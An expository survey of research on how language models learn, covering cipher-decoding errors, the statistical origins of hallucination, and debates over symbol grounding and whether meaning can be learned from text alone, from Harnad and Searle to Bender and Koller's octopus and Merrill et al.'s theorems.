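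Comparing a model's test scores before and after post-training is a poor way to judge how much each stage contributed, because a freshly pretrained model often fails to give its answer in the required form. The largest pretrained Qwen model got 13.6% on MATH-500 under strict rules, and 56.5% when Hassid and colleagues accepted answers in looser formats. This may partly explain why, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found, the best score that models reach after post-training rises steadily with the computing power used for pretraining, while scores straight after pretraining often don't. The loss at the end of pretraining is a better guide to how well a model will do after post-training, even though post-training makes models worse at predicting plain text, as *Information Capacity* (2025) found by using them to compress it.

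On this evidence, post-training by reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, although *Physics of Language Models* cites work in which very long reinforcement learning added new ones. Post-training on enormous numbers of worked solutions can teach new skills, and it does so by training the model to predict text.

### Answers that are improbable as text

If a language model's abilities come from learning to predict text, its errors should reflect that training too. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model would do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood doesn't affect which answer is correct.

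"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-4 does better when the correct answer is a likely sentence, using rot-13, a cipher in which each coded message has exactly one correct decoding. It took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It then used another language model to replace some of the words with unlikely ones and shuffled most of the result, producing sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. The decoding procedure is the same for both, and a person who could follow it would do about equally well on each. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of a list of 1,000 words correctly, so ignorance of spelling wasn't the problem. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53%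 if it was an unlikely one.

Bayes' rule explains the effect. The probability of a decoding given the coded message is proportional to the probability of the coded message given that decoding, multiplied by the probability of the decoding as a piece of text. Suppose the message decodes to "The cook squeezed a lemur over the fish." A model that shifted letters perfectly would rule out every other sentence, however strange this one is. But suppose the model's decoding is slightly unreliable, so that the coded message is only 20 times as probable given "lemur" as given "lemon". If "lemon" is a thousand times as likely as "lemur" in that sentence, the model would give "lemon" odds of 50 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it did this calculation, not that it does. One of GPT-4's errors fits the pattern. Given a coded version of "Well,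 it was not exactly planned from the beginning", with the rarer shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Models that generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer could in principle escape this by working letter by letter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the test on o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model. It was much more accurate, but its score still ranged from 47% on the least likely answers to 92% on the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers. The effect of task rarity mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having the model sort words that all began with the letter i.

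In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) found a larger gap in GPT-4o. With a shift of three, it decoded all of the messages made of English words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. They suspect that the model had memorised the coded forms of common English words, which would also favour probable answers. When asked to write out the table of letter substitutions first, GPT-4o always got the table right if it produced a valid one, but it didn't apply the table reliably. With a shift of three, it decoded only 6% of the nonsense texts correctly. Names are a more ordinary example of text that is hard to predict, since context rarely determines them. In *CipherBank* (2025), a test that included several reasoning models, all models often got names wrong in some of the ciphers.

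These figures come from models of 2023 to 2025 and don't indicate how accurately current models decode ciphers. As a remedy, McCoy and colleagues suggested letting the model run a program. A few lines of code can decode an uncommon word like "lemur" as easily as a common one like "lemon".

### False statements from accurate predictions

The training objective also partly causes a language model's false statements, often called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a pretrained model will make them even if its training text contains no errors.

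"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are as accurate as the evidence allows, but a model that writes out one of the dates has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

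The training loss discourages a model from avoiding every error by always producing "I don't know". Text that begins "She was born on" almost always continues with a date, so giving "I don't know" a high probability there would lead to a very high loss. More generally, low loss requires calibration, which means that things given a probability of 30% should occur about 30% of the time. If a model's probabilities for some group of sentences are too low overall, raising them all by the same factor lowers the loss, so training tends to remove such mismatches.

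Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing the task of writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take an even mixture of true statements and random plausible false ones, and count a statement as recognised if the model's probability for it is above a threshold, namely 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − δ

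where δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. For the unknown birthday there is one true date and there are 364 false ones. The model gives every date 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies all of them as false and is wrong about the half of the mixture that is true. With δ at zero, the formula gives a rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the true figure.

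For facts of this kind, the theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds a birdwatcher has recorded belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about a fifth. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared. The estimate does not apply to facts that follow from a pattern, or to famous people's birthdays, which appear many times.

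Pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so. Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and it does reduce some kinds of error, such as common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't go further because developers aim for high scores on tests that reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance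 of being right is above 90%.

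## What "grounding" can mean

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up a character, finds a string of other characters, looks those up and finds more. A learner who already speaks another language might succeed, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on languages they knew and on their experience of the world. Harnad then imagined someone trying to learn Chinese this way as a first language. This learner would go from one definition to another without finding out what any character means.

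A language model in pretraining seems to be in a similar position. It has far more text than a dictionary contains, but the text only relates words to other words. Harnad was writing about older programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The rules depend only on the symbols' shapes, which are arbitrary (the numeral "2" doesn't look like two of anything). People interpret the symbols in a calculator as numbers, but the calculator works the same way whether or not they do. Harnad asked how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system itself, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

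### The Chinese room

The question grew out of an argument that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980 against the claim that any computer running the right program would understand language. The usual test for such a program was Alan Turing's, which a computer passes if people exchanging written messages with it can't tell it from a person. Searle imagined that a program passes this test in Chinese and that he, knowing no Chinese, follows the program by hand in a closed room. He looks up the incoming characters in a rulebook and copies out the characters it prescribes. A Chinese speaker would accept his answers, but he understands none of them. In an encyclopedia entry on the grounding problem, Harnad (2003) explains why the argument applies to computers. A program does the same thing on any hardware, so if running it were enough for understanding, Searle would understand Chinese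 too.

Nearly everyone accepts that the man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the "systems reply" hold that the room as a whole, including the rulebook and the paper, does. Harnad thinks this only restates the claim that Searle was attacking. But Searle's example doesn't refute the reply either, since a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) concludes more modestly that anyone who believes a symbol-manipulating system understands Chinese now has to explain how.

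Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and microphones. As *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts, Searle answered that the computer in the robot would still be in the same position as the man in the room. The camera would only send him more characters, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera.

Harnad agreed that attaching a camera to a finished symbol system would not be enough, because most of the difficulty lies in picking out the right things in the camera's images. But he thought a system built up from the senses could have meaningful symbols. It would keep copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sense organs, which would let it tell one horse from another. From these it would extract the features that distinguish horses from everything else, and attach the name "horse" to them. Harnad suggested a neural network could learn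 these features. Once the system had learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it could learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra it saw.

### How few words are enough

If "zebra" can be learned from a description, perhaps most words can. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, calculated how many words a person must already know to learn all the others in a dictionary by looking them up.

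Suppose a dictionary defines "lemon" as "a sour fruit" and "sour" as "tasting like a lemon". Someone who knows neither word can't learn either from these entries, but someone who has learned "sour" by tasting things can then learn "lemon". The researchers represented each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every word in a definition to the word being defined. A reader who knows at least one word in every loop of arrows can learn all the remaining words by looking them up in the right order. The researchers call such a collection of known words a grounding set.

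To find the smallest one, they repeatedly removed words that no remaining definition used, which left a "kernel" of about a tenth of the dictionary. They then searched the kernel with optimisation software, because no known method solves this kind of problem quickly in every case.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
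| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest grounding sets contain about 1.5% of each dictionary's words or slightly less. For the two larger dictionaries, the search stopped close to the minimum, so the true figures may be a little lower. No particular set of 373 words is required, because a dictionary has a vast number of grounding sets of the smallest size. On average, words in the kernel are more common than the rest, and people learn them younger.

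Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues simplified the calculation by using only the first meaning of each word and ignoring word order and grammatical words such as "if" and "of". They also counted a word as learned once the reader knew the words in its definition, but a reader who knows "sour", "yellow" and "fruit" may still confuse a lemon with a yellow grapefruit.

The researchers think people almost certainly don't learn one small set of words from experience and all the others from definitions, because experience and explanation mix throughout life. They claim only that some words must come first, and that people learn these by perceiving and handling things. The network shows that people can't learn every word from definitions, but not that they must learn the rest through the senses.

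### Five kinds of grounding

Language models compute with embeddings, which, unlike Harnad's symbols, are not arbitrary. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that embeddings still face a grounding problem, because comparing numbers with other numbers doesn't connect them to things in the world, such as lemons. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. For each, the table gives a case that lacks one of the others.

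| Kind | What it connects | A case without another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word, map or thought and the thing it is about, such as "Paris" and the city | "Quark" refers to quarks, though nobody has seen or touched one (no sensorimotor grounding) |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of perceiving and acting, such as "football" and the feel of kicking a ball | "Unicorn" brings a vivid picture to mind, but there are no unicorns (no referential grounding) |
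| Relational | A word and other words, such as "bachelor" and "unmarried" | Harnad's learner can find out which characters define which, but not what they stand for (no referential grounding) |
| Communicative | The understanding of two speakers, who check that they mean the same thing | Two children can agree on what their invented monster looks like (no referential grounding) |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of information, such as the medical rules in MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections | MYCIN could suggest a diagnosis without ever having seen a patient (no sensorimotor grounding) |

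Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Explaining the word "lemon" by an inner picture of a lemon leaves open what makes the picture about lemons. Definitions can fit together perfectly without determining which world they describe. Conversation and databases have the same limitation, since both rely on representations that must already mean something.

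Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person senses and does. Engineers fit millions of people with it at birth and train a network to predict the next few seconds of each recording. The network connects the word "lemon" to the sight, smell and weight of lemons, so it has full sensorimotor grounding. But it has only learned to continue recordings of people's lives, as a language model learns to continue their texts. They conclude that tying words to sensory data does not by itself make the words refer to anything.

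In his 2023 blog post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad agreed that the problem concerns the connection between words and things. But he uses "sensorimotor grounding" to mean the ability to recognise and handle the things themselves, such as apples, not a link to stored images. The network trained on recordings would fail by this standard too, since it can't pick up an apple. Both sides therefore agree that sensory data are not enough, but disagree about what else could connect a word to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing, even through a long chain of other people, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information.

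### Four hard cases

A person blind from birth uses the word "red" correctly in most conversations. The word has no visual grounding for them, but it has plenty of relational grounding, since they know that blood and ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to green. By most accounts it also refers to the colour red, because others in their community can see it. One of Harnad's correspondents argued that language models are grounded in the same indirect way, through the experiences of the people whose words they learn from. Harnad replied that blind people understand descriptions of colour because they have learned many other words through touch, hearing and movement. The example shows that one word, or a whole family of words, can lack its usual sensory grounding, but not that every word could at once.

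Most people who use the word "uranium" couldn't recognise a lump of it, and many know only that it is a radioactive metal used in power stations. They have little relational grounding for the word and even less sensorimotor grounding, but they still refer to uranium, for the same reason that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can refer to elms. A language model can explain far more about uranium than they can, so if it fails to refer to uranium, the reason isn't a lack of information.

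A thermostat, by contrast, has no words, but its state depends directly on the temperature of the room, and it can warm the room by switching on the heating. Harnad points out that we can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", although nothing in the device represents that rule. On his definition it has no symbols, so it can't have a symbol grounding problem. Whether its state refers to temperature depends on what we require for reference. A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post about their paper objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This is true, but they don't claim that a system with grounded states understands anything.

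A robot without language can do much more than a thermostat. A warehouse robot might find boxes, avoid people and learn from its mistakes which objects are too heavy to lift. For Harnad, learning a category means learning to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, which doesn't require a name. The robot would have sensorimotor abilities and perhaps internal states that refer to boxes, but no relational or communicative grounding. Teaching it to play the sound "box" whenever it detects one wouldn't be enough to give it language. Harnad says that a name becomes a meaningful symbol only when the system can combine it with others into statements, as in "a zebra is a horse with stripes".

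### Concepts and the body

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou challenged the idea that people think in word-like mental symbols. Many cognitive scientists had assumed that the mind translates experience into "amodal" symbols, which keep no trace of the senses they came from. Barsalou objected that nobody had explained how this translation happens. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) treats both this objection, known as the transduction problem, and Harnad's as standing criticisms of the view that the mind is a computer. In 1999, Barsalou proposed that people think with "perceptual symbols", which are stored parts of perceptual experiences. Thinking about a lemon would then partly re-create what happens when one sees, squeezes and tastes it. Psychologists call this re-creation simulation, and the wider view that thinking depends on the body is called embodied cognition.

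In its strong form, the theory is that concepts consist of such simulations. In a weaker form, simulation enriches concepts that could exist without it. On either view, someone who reads the word "kick" might show activity in the parts of the brain that move the leg. If those parts stopped working, the strong form predicts that the person would no longer fully understand "kick", while the weak form predicts that the word would lose some vividness or take longer to understand.

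Abstract words are the hardest test for the strong form, since it is unclear what one would simulate to think of "two" or "therefore". Barsalou has argued that even these have a sensory basis in people. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, cites a recent review of the evidence and concludes that both sensory and amodal representations play central roles in human thought, with mathematics strongly favouring the amodal kind. That supports the weak form. If the strong form held for every possible thinker, a text-only model would have no concepts at all, whereas the weak form allows it concepts with something missing. Proving the strong form for humans wouldn't settle whether it holds for machines, and Barsalou allows that an AI system might have amodal concepts.

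### The pen-pal and the robot

Harnad distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. To pass the verbal version, a system must be able to correspond with people for a lifetime without anyone noticing that it isn't a person. The robotic version also requires it to match people in what it can do with the things it writes about. A robot that wrote about lemons would have to be able to find one, peel it and choose a ripe one at a market. Harnad holds that a system needs these abilities for its words to be grounded, but that they may not be enough for meaning, because a robot could perhaps pass for a lifetime and still feel and mean nothing.

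By December 2025 Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, credited large language models with verbal capacity but accused them of passing the verbal test by cheating. He argued that they exploit an enormous collection of text by people whose words are grounded, a resource Turing had not taken into account. Harnad was responding to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), which argues that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because the people who wrote the training text did the grounding. Harnad adds that a language model can't even learn a word from a definition, as a person can, because a definition teaches only a learner who has grounded the words in it, and the model has grounded none. A model can still teach a person new words, as a dictionary can, because only the learner's words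 need grounding.

If Harnad is right, no conversation could reveal whether a system's words are grounded, so an impressive new chatbot would not refute him. But this also means that his verdict on text-only models follows from his definition rather than from anything they do. If grounding is the ability to recognise and handle things, a model with no camera or arm lacks it, however good its answers are. Whether meaning requires that ability is still an open question. Harnad now calls the motor side of grounding critical, but this is harder to accept in the case of someone paralysed from birth, who could learn what lemons are by looking at them and tasting them, without ever handling one. Harnad could reply that even eye movements and chewing are actions, but then it is unclear how much action grounding requires.

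### Thinking without senses

Chalmers rejects the inference from missing senses to missing thought. The argument he opposes has two premises, that language models lack sensory capacities and that genuine thought requires them. Against the latter, he asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental imagery. His argument has three premises:

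1. We can conceive of a pure thinker.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible, unless there is a specific reason why it isn't.
3. There is no such reason in the case of pure thinkers.

It follows that pure thinkers are possible, and so that thought doesn't require senses.

To support his opening premise, Chalmers describes an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He also cites the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in empty space, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has senses but nothing to use them on. Chalmers concedes that there has probably never been a human pure thinker, since a person born without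 any senses would be unlikely to develop thought.

A follower of Searle would object that describing the system as judging that one plus one is two assumes that its symbols mean one and two. Searle's man could write out a proof about primes in Chinese without having any thoughts about primes. Chalmers doesn't claim to answer every argument against thinking machines, and this objection doesn't depend on the senses. But anyone who is unsure whether symbols alone can amount to thought will be equally unsure whether they have conceived of a thinker or only of a machine that prints theorems.

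The next premise leaves room for cases where something we can imagine turns out to be impossible. Before chemists discovered what water is, someone could have imagined water without hydrogen, which is impossible. Thinking might likewise turn out to have a hidden nature that involves sensing. An AI system without senses that seemed to think would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking is so closely tied to human beings, and adds that a system that schminks would be on a par with one that thinks.

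In defence of the last premise, Chalmers considers five theories that might supply such a reason: that thought depends partly on sensory representations, on relations to the environment, on the use of external tools, on the body, or on movement. Each is plausible as a claim about some thoughts, but it would exclude pure thinkers only if it held for all thoughts, and he finds little support for that. For example, Hilary Putnam argued that what people mean by "water" depends on which liquid is around them, but it is hard to see how "two" could depend on the surroundings in the same way. Chalmers calls his arguments far from conclusive and allows that someone may discover a deeper link between thought and sensing.

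He also sets limits on what a pure thinker could think about. It could think about logic, mathematics and its own existence, and form abstract hypotheses about what causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red" or "painful", or know how to ride a bicycle. If it could also read and write, it could think about much more, because it could learn about particular people and substances from what others write. It would still understand "red" only in part, like Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows all the physical facts about colour but has always lived in a black and white room.

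The premise that language models have no senses is also open to question. Chalmers counts anything as a sense if it takes in information from outside, involves sensory experience, or represents things in an analogue way, as a picture does. By this broad definition, receiving text is a sense. A lack of eyes and ears therefore isn't enough to prove that language models don't think, though none of this shows that they do.

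### Intelligence without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that symbols must be connected to something outside themselves, but deny that it has to be the physical world. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as giving symbols consistent values based on things outside the symbols. They consider a system intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.

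They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text very well without it. But having goals, understanding causes and learning from experience all require it. Pure prediction gives a system no reason to prefer one outcome to another, so the values of its goals must come from outside. To understand causes, it has to act and observe the results, and to learn from experience, it needs feedback on which results were good. A digital environment with stable rules can provide all of this.

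Ma and Narayanan's example is a language model on a server with internet access and instructions to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes and small programs, compare what each activity earns, and spend more time on the profitable ones. A human helper would transfer money and get past checks meant to block bots, but would contribute no ideas. One could object that the helper gives the system a body. They concede that physical intuition may require embodiment, but respond that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That response depends on their list of four abilities, and someone who thinks that knowing how a stack of plates will fall is part of intelligence would reject the list.

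Ma and Narayanan's conclusion contradicts Harnad's less directly than it seems to, because they use "grounding" for something easier to achieve. Suppose a software agent buys lemons for a restaurant. It compares suppliers, reads the cook's complaints about a bad delivery, and orders from someone else the next week. Its use of the word "lemon" has consequences in the world and changes in response to them, which is enough for grounding in Ma and Narayanan's sense. Harnad would still call the agent's words ungrounded, because it couldn't find a lemon in a fruit bowl.

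## The argument that meaning cannot be learned from form

Researchers and journalists had begun to write that BERT and GPT-2 "understand" language. In response, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied Harnad's question about dictionaries to language models. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn what any of it means, however much text it gets. An oral history of the period in Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the paper as the point where arguments over "meaning" and "understanding" came to a head.

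### Form, intent and an octopus

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as the relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve by using the form. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants the listener to open a window. Understanding an utterance means working out the intent behind it. The listener relies partly on the conventional meaning, which an expression keeps in all its uses, and partly on knowledge of the situation. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", for example, the listener has to realise that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

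Their argument has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to communicative intents, which are about things outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out how forms relate to anything outside language.

It follows that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

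To illustrate this, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It has only noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!" It sends the same reply, which satisfies A only because she assumes the sender meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon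 from them. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words to real sticks and bears.

The argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from reading-comprehension questions with marked answers. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the flagship models of 2026, but it does apply to GPT-3 as OpenAI first released it.

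### Is meaning one thing?

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, object to defining meaning by intent alone. If someone carrying a heavy box calls out "door!", one listener might be able to use the word correctly in conversation, another might point to the door, and a third might realise that the person needs help and open it. Sahlgren and Carlsson count each of these as a kind of understanding, and argue that a text-only model can have the first kind, the ability to use words coherently. They also object that, under Bender and Koller's definition, a simple chatbot that books restaurant tables and sorts each reply into a short list of intents would understand language more fully than a model that answers reading-comprehension questions almost as well as people do.

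Bender and Koller could answer that the chatbot grasps only a handful of intents. They also don't need every detail of their definition, which they call a working definition. Their main point is that meaning links language to something that isn't language. Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that a text-only model could not recognise a real bear. The two sides disagree about whether that ability is necessary for meaning or is one ability among several.

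### What a text corpus contains

The octopus overhears two people, while a pretraining corpus contains writing by a huge number of people. Sahlgren and Carlsson suggest that the octopus instead tap a transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for twenty years. People have written a great deal about bears, so the octopus might then give A a sensible answer.

Bender and Koller anticipated this reply and consider the amount of text irrelevant. People constantly have new things to say, so an octopus that relied on remembered exchanges would have to memorise infinitely many of them. But a learner doesn't have to memorise exchanges. A short procedure for adding covers every possible sum, which nobody could memorise, and finding that procedure lowers a model's loss.

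Arithmetic was one of Bender and Koller's test cases. They asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". Its continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and one had no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond any pure language model. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen soon tried their prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right. Hassid and colleagues' models solved far harder problems from text alone. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, attributes the mistake to neglecting a learner's built-in preferences. A learner that favours simple explanations may settle on the rules of addition because they are the simplest account of the sums it has read.

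Text also carries information about the world because people tend to write what they believe, and many of their beliefs are true. Similarly, Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that a speaker's intent must affect their words, or nobody could communicate, and that a learner can observe those effects. However, observing the effects of a hidden cause is not always enough to identify it, as Wei and colleagues' work on hidden states showed. Michael also points out that unusual things may get more attention than ordinary ones. For example, "pigs fly" may well be a more common phrase than "pigs walk".

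Some text even pairs questions with their answers. Bender and Koller had imagined a model trained on all the correct code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. They argued that the model couldn't learn to run a program, because the code doesn't include what each program does with its inputs. Other researchers pointed out that it often does, because programmers write unit tests, which state what a piece of code should produce. A test for a function called "add" might read `assertEquals(add(2, 3), 5)`. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use such tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding. Michael answers that next-token prediction already equips a model to do this, because to predict what follows `assertEquals(add(2, 3),` it has to work out what the function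 returns, without being told that the line is special.

Unit tests are a problem for the argument whether or not they count as form. If they count as more than form, then real training data do not contain only form. If they count as form, then form can carry enough information to learn what programs do. But Java is an easier case than English. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the relation between its inputs and outputs, which can both appear in text, while English words often refer to physical objects, such as lemons, which cannot.

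They also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart in short sessions with a speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. Children learn words best when they and an adult are attending to the same thing. These studies are good evidence that children need other people to learn language, but weak evidence that a machine can't learn meaning from text. Television has pictures as well as speech, so if the studies ruled out learning meaning from text, they would also rule out learning it from video.

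### Do good answers refute the argument?

Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". If a text-only model passed every test, either it had learned meaning, which would refute their argument, or a system can pass every test without learning meaning. The second possibility would refute only their prediction and leave them holding Searle's position on the Chinese room.

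Language models can now easily answer the questions that the octopus was predicted to fail. GPT-3 gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear, though Branwen had to write the prompt carefully, which today's chatbots don't require. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports a result that would have surprised many people in 2020. GPT-3 is the clearer evidence against the prediction, though, because today's chatbots have learned from more than text.

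Bender doesn't think such results matter much. In an online discussion at the conference where she and Koller presented the paper, she said that the thought experiment was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input, not to establish when it could fool A. Koller agreed with a stronger reading, that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that has seen only form. Michael notes that even this claim is weak, because it requires only that the learner would fail some test, so no list of passed tests can refute it.

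People have often stopped accepting a test of understanding once a machine passed it. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about what pronouns refer to, which its designers thought would require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She said the challenge would then not be the test they had thought it was. Statistical systems later scored over 90% while failing other tests of understanding, so her caution was justified. Bender and Koller similarly wrote that if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Any one such response may be right, but Michael warns that someone who always responds this way has stopped taking evidence into account.

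Failing a test doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, since a person who had never heard of bears might give A useless advice. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, conclude that the octopus test can't define understanding, because people sometimes fail such tests and a system might pass by exploiting a weak questioner. They treat test results as inductive evidence, which can only make it more or less probable that a system understands language for some stated purpose.

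By that standard, the results since 2020 count against the claim that form carries too little information, most heavily in arithmetic, where Bender and Koller made a definite prediction. The results have no bearing on the definition of meaning, which is probably why the dispute has continued. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* recounts a public debate in which Bender still maintained that language models don't really understand. The linguist Christopher Potts, quoted in Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, sees growing evidence that they learn to map linguistic forms to human concepts.

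### Two theorems

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, formalized the dispute about unit tests. In their model, a language is a set of strings, and each expression has a value that may depend on the text around it. The learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, rather than reading a corpus, and the result is always correct. This is more than any real corpus offers, since programmers write only some of the possible tests and sometimes get them wrong.

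The learner asks a finite number of questions and then produces a representation of each expression. A judge, which cannot ask questions, takes two representations and a context and decides whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages counts as learnable if a single learner and a single judge get every case right in every language of the class.

Learning is possible whenever an expression has the same value in every context, as in a language of sums where "2+2" always equals 4. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each has the same value as "2+2". The answer is no for "0", "1", "2" and "3" and yes for "4", so the learner stores the position of "4" in the list. The search for "1+3" also stops at "4", so the learner stores the same number. The judge can then compare two expressions by checking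 whether their stored numbers are equal. The search always ends, because the list eventually reaches the expression itself. The method is extremely slow for long expressions, but the theorem only concerns whether learning is possible.

Learning can fail when values vary with context, as they do for variables in programs and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues prove this with programs of the following kind:

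```
def leq() -> bool:
    return 150 < M
print(leq())
```

The program prints True if 150 is less than M and False otherwise. Other programs in the language replace 150 with another number, n. M is the same in every program, either a whole number or infinity, but nobody tells the learner its value. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that the judge can tell, for any n, whether the two have the same value.

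Suppose that M is infinite. Then `leq()` is True for every n. The learner has to stop asking at some point, so say that it has checked every n up to 100 and found `leq()` equal to `True` each time. Now suppose that M had been 101 instead. Since 100 is less than 101, every answer would have been the same:

| Hidden value of M | n = 1 | n = 100 | n = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | True | True | False |
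| Infinity | True | True | True |

The learner has the same evidence in both cases, so it produces the same representations. The judge then gets n = 150 and has nothing to distinguish the two languages, so it gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a learner that checked up to a million would fail if M were 1,000,001.

The proof is correct, but it depends on n having no upper limit. If n is always below 1,024, the learner can ask about 512 first. If the answer is True, M is more than 512, and the learner asks about 768. If it is False, the learner asks about 256. Each answer halves the remaining range, so about ten questions are enough to find M. Merrill and colleagues point this out. Their standard also allows no errors, whereas people understand one another despite frequent mistakes. A learner that saw a million Trues and concluded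 that M was infinite might be wrong, but only about numbers of a million or more.

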